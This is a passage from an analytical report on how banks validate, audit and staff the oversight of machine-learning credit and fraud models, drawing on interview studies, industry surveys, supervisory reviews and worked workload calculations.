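or 180 validators in total. Few banks could supply that many. Several banks could run the experiment together, or each validator could review several models, some with the tool and some without.

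A single bank can still learn something from a small exercise. It could prepare eight versions of an old loan model and plant a known fault in four of them, such as a leaked input, a wrong definition of default or missing ages filled in with the average. The other four would be sound, because otherwise a validator who objected to every version would get a perfect score. Each validator would review half of the versions with SHAP charts and half by running the model directly, and the bank would vary which versions came with charts from one validator to the next. It would record the faults found, the hours spent and the sound versions rejected.

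## What validators and auditors say they need from explanations

Several research teams have interviewed people in finance about what they need from explanations of AI systems, but none of the teams identified any participant as a model validator or internal auditor. Most of the evidence about these two groups comes from developers and project managers who have to satisfy them.

### Who took part in the interviews

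Two early studies covered several industries. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, five of whom worked in banking or finance. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and about 30 people who described how their organisations used them. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led the interviews with the data scientists.

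Three later studies cover only finance. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, spoke to Dutch banks and supervisors about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering detection. Hadji Misheva, Jaggi and colleagues (2021), in *Audience-Dependent Explanations for AI-Based Risk Management Tools*, interviewed people at Swiss financial firms. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in the preprint *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed people mostly at European institutions from April to November 2025.

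| Study | Interviews | Participants | Closest to a validator or internal auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 22 | 22 practitioners at 20 companies | Nobody |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Number not given | About 50 people at about 30 organisations | Nobody identified |
| Kuiper and colleagues | 13 | 21 employees of three banks and two supervisors | Some compliance and risk officers, number not given |
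| Hadji Misheva and colleagues | 7 | 11 people at four fintechs, a bank, an insurer and a banking association | Risk expertise at the insurer |
| Evite and colleagues | 20 | 20 finance professionals | Two people with some duties as an "internal regulator" |

Evite and colleagues put each participant into one main category, usually the most senior role, which may hide some relevant people. A project manager who also validates models, for example, would not be counted as a validator. In one interview question, they also treated developing and validating models as a single kind of work. The two part-time internal regulators worked for an AI vendor and an electronic money issuer, not for a bank.

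People also use the word "audit" for different jobs. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that every machine-learning model in a financial firm has to pass an "internal audit", but they meant a review by risk and legal teams using tests from SR 11-7. That review is mostly validation. A data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues about winning the trust of "internal audit, be that legal or compliance, fair lending". People outside finance use the word even more loosely. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 AI auditors and builders of audit tools, whose backgrounds included journalism, advocacy and academia. Probably few of them had jobs like a bank's internal auditor.

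### What validators look for

Bhatt and colleagues got the most detailed account of validation in these interviews from a supplier that explains credit models for financial institutions. It said its clients' data scientists first train a model until it is accurate enough. Risk analysts then run stress tests and, before launch, review Shapley explanations to see whether the model relies on the same inputs a person would. The supplier also planned to average the explanations over everyone the model refuses, to give the analysts an overview.

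This review tests whether the model looks plausible, and an explanation can look plausible without being faithful to the model. If the personal-loan model relied on leaked data, an unfaithful explanation might still list income and missed payments, and the analysts would approve the model because the list matched their expectations. The analysts therefore have good reason to want fidelity, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone measured it. Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations judged explanations of the loan and insurance models among their examples by completeness, a much weaker test that checks only whether the shares add up.

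The clearest request for explanations that accurately reflect the model comes from a guide rather than an interview. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) warns that post hoc tools approximate a model and may not explain it accurately. It points to models with a constrained structure as an alternative because validators can read them directly.

Developers provide most of the evidence on stability. The data scientist who spoke of internal audit told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave him very different results depending on the random seed and the inputs. He found SHAP consistent but did not claim that this made it good enough. Many others in the study were also uneasy about both methods. Validators probably share this concern, since they have to distinguish faults in the model from noise in the explanation, but these interviews don't establish that.

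For model reviews, the data scientists in the Bhatt study hoped to make the small changes to inputs that SR 11-7 recommends. These changes test the stability of the model itself and do not require an attribution method.

Some insurers use explanations to improve simpler models, which leaves validators less dependent on the explanations. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), an insurance case study, reports that most of the machine-learning experts interviewed preferred interpretable models or had to use them. Some first fitted a complex model such as boosted trees, used SHAP to find interactions between inputs, and added those interactions to a simpler, interpretable model. For example, if SHAP suggests that a driver's age matters more in powerful cars, the developer can add one term for that combination. The validator can read the term and test it on claims data, so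 the check depends little on whether SHAP described the complex model correctly.

In public, model risk staff have asked for changes to the process more than for better explanations. *Model validation*, a page of reports from the trade publication Risk.net, says that model managers at an industry conference wanted to be involved during development and expected the first line to take charge of testing AI models. Early involvement would let validators object to a bad input before the developers build a model around it, but it would also make them somewhat less independent.

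### What auditors need in order to follow a decision

Traceability comes up most often for auditors. They need to be able to follow a past decision back to its data, model version and approvals. The most relevant interviewee, a project manager at an AI vendor who certifies AI systems, told Evite and colleagues that she sorts systems into four levels of autonomy. She requires more rigorous explanations and a more detailed audit trail where the risk is higher.

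She wants the trail to be as readable as possible, but says the right amount of detail depends on where in the process someone is looking. At the last step, the explanation to a customer can simply be that the balance was too low. Explanations of earlier steps have to be more technical because their readers are developers or auditors.

Hadji Misheva and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of auditors. They divide the audience for explanations into model developers and everyone else, placing "risk audit teams" in the non-technical group with executives, lawyers and regulators. Their scheme leaves out technically trained people who check models built by others, so it does not fit most validators. It may fit many auditors better, but the researchers do not report interviewing any.

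The two views are compatible if auditors need explanations for two tasks. An auditor needs the full technical record to reproduce an old refusal and its explanation. She also needs to tell the audit committee, in plain words, how many of the 25 refusals she picked the bank could reproduce. The data scientist who described winning internal audit's trust gave his reviewers plots and other information so that they could "carry that up the chain", which supports the need for plain language, though his reviewers may have been compliance staff rather than auditors.

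Papers on auditing AI also stress records, but they offer definitions rather than evidence from auditors. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to get accurate and relevant material for answering concrete audit questions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes Li and Goel (2024), who list traceability, reproducibility and understandability among the things that improve auditability. An auditor who asks for an explanation may therefore get a chart when she needs a log entry.

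The volume of decisions affects what a bank has to store. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), an analysis of a fraud model, says that compliance officers and regulators need to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment. The system handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08 percent are fraudulent. It catches 83 percent of the fraud, and 71 percent of the payments it flags are fraudulent. If it blocks every payment it flags, it blocks about 3,900 a day, including about 1,100 legitimate ones. The bank can't tell in advance which of these customers will complain, so it has to save a record for every block. (The same analysis assigns validation to data scientists and engineers, so independent validators are missing from it as well.)

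Access to data can be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the explanation. One of the Swiss interviewees said that most explanation methods need all the data in one place, while financial firms restrict data to particular teams. An auditor could be allowed to see every record and still be unable to rerun an explanation if nobody has stored the reference data where she can use it.

### What supervisors want and what banks expect them to want

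Kuiper and colleagues asked the two Dutch supervisors which of ten kinds of information they considered relevant to their work, and asked the banks which ones they thought were relevant to supervisors. The supervisors said yes to all ten in every use case. The banks gave five sets of answers, since not every bank discussed every use case:

| Information | Bank answers calling it relevant, out of five |
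|---|---|
| Principles and rules behind the design | 5 |
| Process of design, development and testing | 5 |
| Data behind an outcome | 4 |
| Data for training and testing | 4 |
| People accountable for the system | 4 |
| How the firm trains those who explain it | 4 |
| Performance and accuracy | 3 |
| How the firm handles feedback | 3 |
| Reasons for a particular outcome | 2 |
| People who designed and built the system | 1, and 1 in part |

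Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors want an explanation of the whole system, including the process and people around the model, while banks tend to think only of the model. The banks' answers don't fit this conclusion very well, because the two items that every bank included concern the process around the model, and only two answers included the reasons for a particular outcome. One bank thought supervisors would want all ten kinds of information about consumer credit, while another named six.

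The supervisors' answers are also hard to interpret, because supervisors could say yes to everything without having to set priorities. If the researchers had asked them to choose three of the ten, a validator would know better what to put first in the file. One of the four researchers works for the Dutch central bank, which may have made it easier to reach supervisors but could also have made bank staff more cautious.

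The interviews also show that banks can restrict themselves more than the rules do. The supervisors said that in principle they do not rule out any type of AI. But one of them said that complex models for credit risk may fail requirements such as traceability and replicability, and that a bank has to run a new model in the background for at least three years before approval. Bank staff were reluctant to start such a long process. The group suggested more contact between banks and supervisors while a model is in development.

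Four years later, two project managers at one bank told Evite and colleagues that the ECB and the European Banking Authority do not allow neural networks or complex boosted models in decision-making. This overstates the restriction, at least for capital models, because the ECB's 2025 guidance sets conditions for machine learning rather than banning it. Interviews are good evidence of such beliefs, which matter because a validator who believes in a ban might reject a model that the supervisor would have accepted.

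Supervisors and validators may also need explanations that the model's users should not see. One Dutch bank used a simple model to mark mortgage applications with traffic-light colours, and it withheld details from the employees handling the applications so that they could not game the system.

### Accuracy and compliance before explanation

Evite and colleagues asked their participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their ranking. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are "hygiene factors", meaning that a system without them is unacceptable however well the firm can explain it, but having them earns little praise. Ease of understanding then determines whether people adopt the system, while cost and speed limit what is practical.

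The quotations partly support this. One participant at a bank said that clients would stop using a tool after an inaccurate answer, and the vendor's certifier called compliance an "unbreachable barrier to entry". But another banker treated accuracy as solved because the models his bank allows are already stable and predictable. A participant who was building a prototype ranked compliance last because the tool already limited the information it gave out.

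The researchers interpret a low rank for compliance as a sign that people take it for granted. That may be true of some participants, but under this interpretation both a high and a low rank support the theory. The researchers also chose not to analyse the rankings statistically, which is sensible with 20 people selected through personal contacts and referrals. As a result, the paper does not establish how widely participants shared this order of priorities.

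Compliance and explanation are also hard to separate. The certifier said that a financial system would not get approval without explainability. Another participant warned that an inaccurate explanation makes matters worse. The researchers counted this as a reason to put accuracy first, but a validator would call it a demand for fidelity. Fidelity was not among the five options, so the ranking doesn't measure how much people value it.

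Checking accuracy first makes sense for a validator, but model developers in the Swiss interviews said accuracy alone can't be trusted, because a model may have learned from noise.

Difficulty understanding explanations caused the most practical trouble. A developer at one bank showed SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients, and the team could not follow them. He sorted the inputs by hand into three groups, by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. This helped his colleagues, but a validator would lose a lot of detail. For example, "inverse" might describe an estimated risk that falls steadily as income rises, or one that drops suddenly at an income of 30,000.

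A participant at an AI vendor used a language model to put Shapley values into words. This step can introduce further errors, and a participant at another vendor said that people have to keep checking such text by hand. An auditor should compare a sample of the text with the original values.

### Two proposals about who needs what

*Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England staff working paper (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), uses analysis to distinguish first-line model checkers from second-line checkers and other audiences. This is more useful than the Swiss division because the two kinds of checker may have similar training but different access. A first-line checker can ask the developer directly why an input is there, while a second-line checker needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

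The method changes a model's inputs, records the outputs and estimates Shapley values, without looking at the model's inner workings. The paper applies it to a model of mortgage defaults. A second-line checker could use it on a vendor's model if she can run the model on enough cases. The paper does not test whether real checkers find more faults this way.

*Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, matches explanation methods to the duties of six groups, most of them non-technical. Wilson considers interpretable models useful for regulatory and risk management work where readability matters more than a small gain in accuracy. She also warns that post hoc methods, as "models of models", can disagree with one another. Her matches are a proposal based on earlier research and industry practice.

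### How well the expected pattern holds

One would expect validators to care most about fidelity and stability, and auditors about traceability, reproducibility and plain language. The table sets this against the available evidence:

| Role | Main question | Explanation used | Property that matters most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model fail on these cases? | SHAP, LIME, rankings of inputs | Stability | Interviews with developers |
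| Model validator | Does the model really work the way the developer claims? | Shapley explanations, small changes to inputs | Fidelity, then stability | Use described by others; properties inferred |
| Internal auditor | Can the bank show how it reached and approved this decision? | Logs, validation files, a plain summary | Traceability and reproducibility, then plain language | Mostly inferred |
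| Supervisor | Does the bank understand and control the whole system? | Records of the model and of the process around it | Traceability | Interviews at two supervisors |

The pattern is plausible, but the interviews confirm only parts of it, mainly for developers and supervisors. The inference about fidelity seems fairly safe, because a validator who approves a model based on a wrong explanation has failed at the main part of her job. The French supervisor's levels of explanation also support this inference, since they give validators the deepest level. The inference that auditors need plain language is the weakest, because the certifier expected them to want more technical detail than other readers.

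Small samples are a particular problem when a study mixes many roles. Evite and colleagues justify their 20 interviews with research that found that similar studies often stop producing new themes after 9 to 17. That is little help for a role with only two representatives. If one internal auditor in five has a certain need, the chance that it comes up in interviews with two auditors is at most

1 − 0.8² = 36 percent

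With 15 auditors, it would be about 96 percent.

Participants may also describe what they ought to do rather than what they do, and the experiment with external auditors showed how far stated views and behaviour can differ. A validator could sincerely tell an interviewer that she values fidelity and then approve models because the SHAP chart looks familiar. Evite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify what people told them and may have missed abandoned projects and other unpublicised failures.

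Researchers could learn more by watching validators and auditors at work. They could follow ten validations from start to finish and record which explanations the validator opened, whether she tested their fidelity, and how often an explanation changed her verdict.

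## What surveys show about skills and staffing

Surveys cover far more firms than interviews do, but the largest ones describe whole firms, not the people who check the models. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the FCA collected answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Boosted trees like those in the personal-loan model were the most common type of AI, making up 32 percent of all reported uses, about three times the share of the next type.

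### How well firms say they understand their AI

The two authorities asked each firm how well it understood the AI in its operations, whether built in-house or bought. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 percent reported a "partial understanding" and 34 percent a "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the gap largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own.

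These percentages come from about 100 firms, so each point represents roughly one firm. Even if the firms had been a random sample, a difference of 12 points would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The answers also depend heavily on who fills in the form. For example, a head of data science could honestly report complete understanding for a firm whose validators have never refitted a boosted-tree model.

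Among firms already using AI, 81 percent applied some explanation method. Rankings of inputs were the most common, at 72 percent, followed by Shapley values at 64 percent, and more than half of the firms used three or more methods. The 81 percent amounts to about 72 firms, but only about 34 firms claimed to understand their AI completely, so at least nearly 40 used explanation methods without claiming complete understanding. Their caution is sensible, given what the experiments found about these tools. But the figures count a firm that uses Shapley values on one model the same as a firm that uses them on fifty, and they don't show whether validators or only developers look at the results.

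The Bank of England published the next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Lewis Silkin report that 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24 percent did for third-party systems. These figures do not show that understanding has more than doubled since 2024, because the earlier question was about how well firms understood their AI, not what they relied on. The Bank and the FCA also had a different set of respondents in 2026, and most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms, out of 196, that completed the full survey. Taking part was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, and firms with well-organised AI programmes may have been more willing to describe them.

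The percentage of firms that lack a skill can also differ a lot from the percentage of systems at those firms. Ten respondents accounted for 62 percent of the high-materiality systems in the 2026 survey. If those ten lacked deep technical understanding of their own systems, most of the high-materiality systems would be at firms without that understanding, even if every other respondent had it.

The results for third-party systems are more worrying. They made up 53 percent of high-materiality systems, and 81 percent of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for them. A validator who has only the vendor's assurance is relying on the seller's own account of the product. She can still run her own back-test, as described earlier, but the survey doesn't show how many validators do.

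### Shortages of skills

In 2024, a quarter of firms called insufficient talent a large constraint on their use of AI, and another 32 percent called it a medium one. Only 19 percent called safety, security and robustness a large constraint, though the Bank ranked it first overall. These answers concern the use of AI in general, so they do not show whether firms had trouble hiring developers or validators.

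Officials held three roundtables in late 2025, one each with UK-focused banks, the largest global banks and insurers. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), second-line risk teams remain cautious about AI, which may delay its introduction. The Bank suggests that a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to be able to demonstrate full compliance may explain this caution. Participants disagreed about whether it was excessive. It is hard for people outside the team to tell whether a validator is slow because she doesn't understand a model or because she has found a problem with it.

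*Humans struggle to keep pace with machine learning*, a Risk.net article from around 2018, quotes a senior risk manager at a large bank who wanted regulators to invest in teaching model validators the basics of complex machine learning. He compared this with the seminars banks had once given regulators on the mathematics of capital models.

Internal auditors are even harder to identify in these figures, because the British authorities surveyed firms as a whole. A survey of heads of audit would be more reliable if it asked for counts instead of ratings, because another person could check the counts in the audit files. It could ask how many of their staff repeated a validator's test in the past year, or how many had ever found an error in such a test.

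### More models under "mature" governance

The best recent figures on how many models banks have to oversee come from a survey sponsored by Moody's, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing model inventories and documentation. Moody's and Risk.net surveyed 79 model risk leaders in January and February 2026. Moody's reports in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* that every bank surveyed had more models than two years earlier. The number had grown by more than half at 9 percent of retail banks, 16 percent of commercial banks and 17 percent of investment banks. Many banks had fewer than 50 models, but about a fifth of commercial banks and most investment banks had around 1,000 or more.

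These leaders know their inventories, so the counts are probably fairly accurate. But some of the growth may only reflect relabelling, because supervisors have widened the definition of a model and banks have added existing compliance and fraud tools to their inventories. Validators still have to review these relabelled tools, even though they aren't new risks.

More than half of the respondents in each group described their governance as mature, including 67 percent at investment banks. Moody's explains that "mature" meant having a central inventory, defined materiality tiers, independent validation and oversight. This definition doesn't cover staffing or skills, so a bank can meet it and still have too few validators, or validators who can't test a boosted-tree model.

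The groups also appear to be small. The published percentages for investment banks (17, 44 and 67) are all consistent with a group of 18, in which one bank changes a result by almost six points. Respondents who run model risk management are also rating their own work when they call it mature.

Machine-learning models are a minority of the inventory, but their share is growing. Between 17 and 28 percent of respondents, depending on the type of bank, named AI and machine-learning models as their fastest-growing kind. About 44 percent of investment banks and 43 percent of retail banks had modified their governance for such models. Moody's recommends extending the existing framework rather than building a separate one for AI, because a model that combines a traditional formula with machine learning could be covered by neither. This is a good argument, but Moody's also has a commercial interest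 in making it, because its product is a single inventory.

### Five skill profiles

None of the surveys breaks the workforce down by skill. The five profiles below are one way to think about that breakdown, and one person may fit two of them.

A quantitative validator has trained in statistics or economics and learned the job on scorecards and capital models. A machine-learning specialist knows how software fits boosted trees or language models but may never have worked in lending. A technology and data auditor examines access rights, software changes and how data moves between systems. A generalist auditor comes from accounting or operations and is good at testing whether people followed a procedure. An outside specialist, usually from a consultancy, may have any of these skills but does not work for the bank.

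| Profile | Can check alone | Needs help with | Likely to miss | Basis for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative validator | Back-tests, calibration, comparison with an old scorecard | How boosting settings affect the model; tests of agents | Interactions between inputs; an explanation made with the wrong reference group | Reasoning |
| Machine-learning specialist | Leakage, refits with new seeds, fidelity of explanations | Lending law, the definition of default, downturns | A data fault that has a plausible story | Evidence from data scientists, in the study by Kaur and colleagues |
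| Technology and data auditor | Completeness of the inventory, change logs, whether the approved file is the one in use | Whether a validator chose the right test | A well-documented model that is badly calibrated | Reasoning |
| Generalist auditor | Approvals, closure of findings, complaints | Any judgement about a statistical test | A validation file that is complete but wrong; a correct warning from an AI system | Reasoning for the file; evidence from external auditors, in the study by Commerford and colleagues, for the warning |
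| Outside specialist | The tests named in the contract | The bank's data and unwritten habits | A later use of the model that nobody mentioned to her | Reasoning |

The middle columns are also inferred from what each job normally involves. The two pieces of evidence come from people in related jobs, so they make it plausible that bank staff make these errors but don't show how common the errors are.

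The missing ages from the earlier example show how the profiles complement one another. A developer has filled every blank age with 38, and the estimated risk peaks there. The quantitative validator may find that the model's average estimate matches the default rate and check no further. The machine-learning specialist sees the peak but may attribute it to mortgages. The technology and data auditor doesn't assess the curve, but traces the age field back to the application form and finds the line of code that replaces blanks with 38. The generalist auditor probably finds nothing unless the bank's policy requires developers to record how they treat missing data, in which case she can easily see that the record is missing.

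A large bank can employ all of these people, but a small lender may have one quantitative validator and two generalist auditors, in which case nobody there is likely to find the line of code.

### What happens when the inventory grows

How growth affects reviews depends on a few quantities that a bank can measure. The figures here are invented for illustration, except for the materiality mix, which comes from the 2024 British survey. Firms in that survey rated 16 percent of their AI uses as high materiality, 22 percent as medium and 62 percent as low. Real inventories also contain many models that are not AI, and their mix may differ.

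Suppose a bank has 400 models and ten validators. Each validator works 1,600 hours a year and spends 60 percent of that time on validations, with the rest going to follow-up of old findings, meetings and training. The team therefore has 9,600 hours. The bank's policy sets the following schedule:

- 64 high-materiality models, 90 hours each, every year: 5,760 hours
- 88 medium ones, 60 hours each, every two years: 2,640 hours a year
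- 248 low ones, 10 hours each, every two years: 1,240 hours a year.

The total is 9,640 hours, so the team can just keep up. If the inventory grows by half, as it did at some of the banks in the Moody's survey, and the mix stays the same, the work rises to 14,460 hours. The last column below shows the effect of also cutting the team by a fifth.

| | 400 models, 10 validators | 600 models, 10 validators | 600 models, 8 validators |
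|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 9,640 | 14,460 | 14,460 |
| Hours available | 9,600 | 9,600 | 7,680 |
| If the schedule stays: hours per high-materiality model | 90 | 60 | 48 |
| If the depth stays: months between reviews of such a model | 12 | 18 | 23 |

In a PwC survey of more than 1,000 executives at American financial firms, almost eight in ten expected their workforce to shrink by at least 20 percent within five years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026). That forecast was for the whole firm, and a bank might spare its validators. But the executives also expected risk management to be among the areas with the largest productivity gains, which makes it a natural place to look for savings.

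Shallower reviews are hard to notice from outside. A validator whose time is cut from 90 hours to 60 still has to read the documentation and write a report, so they will probably spend less time on open-ended work, such as searching for leaked inputs or reading the files on which the model and its benchmark disagree. The report looks much the same as last year's, and an auditor who checks whether each validation took place on time would find the bank in full compliance with its policy.

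A fault that appears in a model at a random time waits, on average, half the review interval for the next review, so extending the interval from 12 to 18 months adds three months to the average wait. For a bank that grants 10,000 personal loans a year, that means about 2,500 more loans granted using a faulty model, unless monitoring catches the fault earlier. It may not, since firms in the 2026 British survey reported controls before launch more often than continued monitoring and review.

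The bank could also review its important models first. Reviewing all 96 of them at full depth every year takes 8,640 hours, which leaves 960 hours for the other 504 models. Those need 5,820 hours a year, so a model on a two-year schedule would be reviewed about once every twelve years. With eight validators, the team could not finish reviewing even the important models each year.

### Hiring, retraining and outside help

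Filling the gap of about 4,900 hours would take five more validators. In the PwC survey, 62 percent of firms planned to hire people with AI expertise in the coming year, 61 percent to retrain or develop existing staff, and 57 percent to use outside suppliers. PwC sells advice on all three, and the executives surveyed were answering about AI across the firm. Many of the people these firms hire will build models rather than check them, which will add to the validators' workload.

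Pay makes this worse. According to Cyprus Mail, 91 percent of the executives said their firms were raising pay for employees with AI skills, and 58 percent planned to link pay to productivity gained through AI. A validator who stops a bad model can't show such a gain as easily as a developer who launches a model. If a bank linked pay to these gains in both roles, it would give its best machine-learning specialists a financial incentive to leave validation. Newer competitors also want these specialists. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* identifies workforce preparedness as one of the main differences between financial technology companies and established firms.

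New validators also take time to become productive. Suppose each works at half speed in the first year and takes up 200 hours of colleagues' time. Each then completes 480 of the usual 960 hours of validation work, or 280 after subtracting colleagues' time. Five new validators would add 1,400 hours, less than a third of what the bank needs. A bank that waits until reviews are overdue before hiring will stay behind for at least another year.

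Outside specialists start faster, and they are clearly the better choice for a rare task. A bank with one AI agent that pays refunds doesn't need a permanent employee to run simulated attacks on it. But someone at the bank has to write the contract and must know enough to ask for the right tests. A specialist hired only to check a model's accuracy may never learn that staff also use its estimates to set credit limits. A consultancy also has a conflict of interest if it helped build the model or sells the tool that explains it. When the specialist leaves, the bank loses her knowledge of the model unless it has paid for code and notes that its own validators can use to repeat the tests.

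### Mixed teams

A team with different skills finds more faults only if its members do not all miss the same ones. Suppose a quantitative validator has a 50 percent chance of finding a leaked input and a data specialist has a 40 percent chance. If their chances are independent, at least one of them finds it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7

If two reviewers start with the same SHAP chart and it doesn't show the leak, both will tend to miss it, and the second reviewer adds little. They should look separately and write down what they find before comparing notes. This takes little extra work, though it does take some discipline when everybody is busy.

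It matters which line the members come from. A technology auditor on loan to the validators would lose her independence, so the validation team would do better to hire its own data specialist. Auditors have the same problem if they borrow a validator to review his own colleagues' work. Banks sometimes need an outsider because everyone inside who understands the model has already worked on it.

### Training and certification

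In 2025, ISACA, the professional association for technology auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. For a technology auditor, this kind of course adds modestly to what she already knows. It could teach a generalist enough to recognise that a validation file has no test for leakage, and noticing such gaps is a large part of her job, but it will not enable her to run the test.

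Better recognition of faults is worth more than it sounds. In the earlier sampling example, 10 percent of validations were deficient and an auditor who spotted half of the deficient files she read had a 72 percent chance of finding at least one among 25. If training raises her rate from half to three-quarters, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁵ ≈ 86 percent

Without the training, she would have to read 38 files to do as well, 13 more than with it. At 12 hours a file, those extra files would add 156 hours to every audit, whereas she takes the course only once.

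That calculation assumes that the training works, but an exam only measures what a person knew on the day. A bank could test whether certified auditors find more faults by comparing them with uncertified colleagues in a planted-fault exercise like the one proposed for validators. Without such a test, a certificate is reasonable evidence that someone is interested and has studied, but rather weak evidence that the department can audit a loan model. Heads of audit who need to show that their staff are competent may be tempted to treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

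### Choosing what to review, and what not to build

Risk-based selection determines which models the staff shortage affects, but it doesn't add any staff hours. Validators, like auditors, can also review a small random sample of models rated low-risk to catch wrong ratings. If 5 percent of the 372 low-risk models in the example have a serious fault, a random sample of 40 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 10 hours per model, the sample would take 400 hours to review. If reviewers found a serious fault, the bank would know that its ratings need work, but faulty models outside the sample would remain undetected.

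Banks can also limit the demand for validation. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk management at Citigroup, says in Moody's research that many institutions have policies against using AI in models for regulatory submissions or business decisions. Such a policy would exclude the personal-loan model altogether, so a narrower rule seems better. A bank could require a department to show, before it starts a new model, that the validators have the time and skills to check it within the year. The department would then see the cost of checking and might offer to pay for another validator.

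### AI tools for validators and auditors

Language models can summarise documentation, write test code and draft reports. Moody's, which sells products in this market, reports that many banks are exploring such uses in monitoring, documentation and validation, partly to handle more models without a matching increase in staff. It describes what banks intend but does not report how many faults the tools found or missed.

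The saving is probably smaller than it appears. Suppose a tool saves 20 of the 90 hours on an important model by drafting the report and the routine code, and the validator needs 8 hours to check its output. The net saving is 12 hours on each of 96 models, or about 1,150 hours a year. That is more than one extra validator would provide, but only about a quarter of the shortage in the example. The bank could save more by skipping the 8 hours of checking, and a team behind schedule will feel some pressure to do so.

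For auditors, a tool could read all 600 validation files and flag the weak ones. Suppose 30 files are deficient, and the tool flags 24 of them along with 57 of the 570 sound ones. The auditor then reads 81 files instead of 600, and about 30 percent of them are deficient, compared with 5 percent in a typical random sample. But the tool missed six deficient files among the 519 it passed. If she reads 60 of those 519 at random, she has only about a 50 percent chance of finding even one of the six.

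Planted errors are a better test. The bank takes 50 error-free files, puts a known error in each and runs them through the tool. If the tool catches 40, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 70 and 90 percent. The planted errors should include difficult ones, such as a wrong definition of default, as well as missing signatures. Validators can test code written by a tool the same way, by running it on loans for which they already know the number of defaults.

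Somebody has to be responsible for testing the tool that validators use. The validators themselves are a poor choice, because a validator with a backlog benefits from a tool that finds nothing wrong. A colleague who does not use the tool could test it, and internal audit could check that the test took place. If the auditors use the same tool, an outsider may have to do it. SR 26-2 also does not cover assistants built on language models, even when they are used to test models that it covers.

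Supervisors may not be able to fill the gap soon. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 48 percent of 130 regulatory authorities were still exploring AI for their own work or not engaged with it. Examiners can question a bank's AI tool without using one themselves, but they will have less experience of how such tools fail.

The tools are also often bought from vendors. In the 2024 British survey, 64 percent of AI uses in risk and compliance came from third parties, about twice the share for firms as a whole. A validator who uses a bought tool to examine a bought model has two vendors to question. If the tool runs on the same language model as the assistant that helped the developer write the documentation, it may also miss a mistake for the same reason the assistant made it. The validator can reduce that risk by using a different language model for the review and doing at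 least one important test without either model.

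## What inspections, enforcement and failures reveal

In surveys, firms describe themselves. Supervisors and prosecutors can read a firm's files and compare them with its policies, and sometimes the two disagree.

### Reviews across several firms

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial supervisor, examined how selected banks manage the risks of their AI models. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the paper as a set of good practices that MAS saw during the review. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*, the tests in the paper include changing inputs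 to see how outputs respond, checking subgroups of customers separately, and simulating attacks.

A validator can cite such a list to show a developer that other banks run these tests. But a list of good practices is weak evidence about the banks that don't follow them. MAS also gives about nine pages to how banks develop AI and only about one to how they validate it.

Britain's PRA was more critical. In October 2025 it presented its concerns to 21 firms at two meetings for chief risk officers, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose model inventories did not match their own rating policies. In the PRA's example, the policy rates every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but the inventory lists AI models as low.

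This is a serious fault because a low rating usually means less validation. An internal auditor could find every mismatch in a morning by sorting the inventory by type of model, without using any statistics. The PRA does not say how many firms had the problem or why. Somebody may have filled in the inventory carelessly, or a department may have wanted to avoid an expensive review.

The PRA also found that firms often based how frequently they monitored a model on its rating, but generally set no numerical limits in their policies. It considers current monitoring of AI models too infrequent and warns that six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. It suggests measurable triggers for a new validation, fallback models pre-approved by the firm and, in extreme cases, a switch to turn the model off.

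The PRA tested four explanation methods that rank a model's inputs by importance, including SHAP and LIME. It applied each to four types of model, using data for which it knew the true order of importance. Only five of the 16 rankings put the most important input first. Two put the 35th most important input second. The PRA attributes the errors to correlated inputs and concludes that such methods are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves.

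If an explanation ranks the 35th input highly, the comparison gives a validator reason to distrust the ranking as a guide to what drives defaults, but not necessarily as a description of the model. When inputs are correlated, the model may really rely on that input.

### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss shows how a bank can run a model wrongly after its validators have approved it, although the loss did not involve AI. The bank's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The main accounts are a January 2013 report by the bank's management task force and a March 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee.

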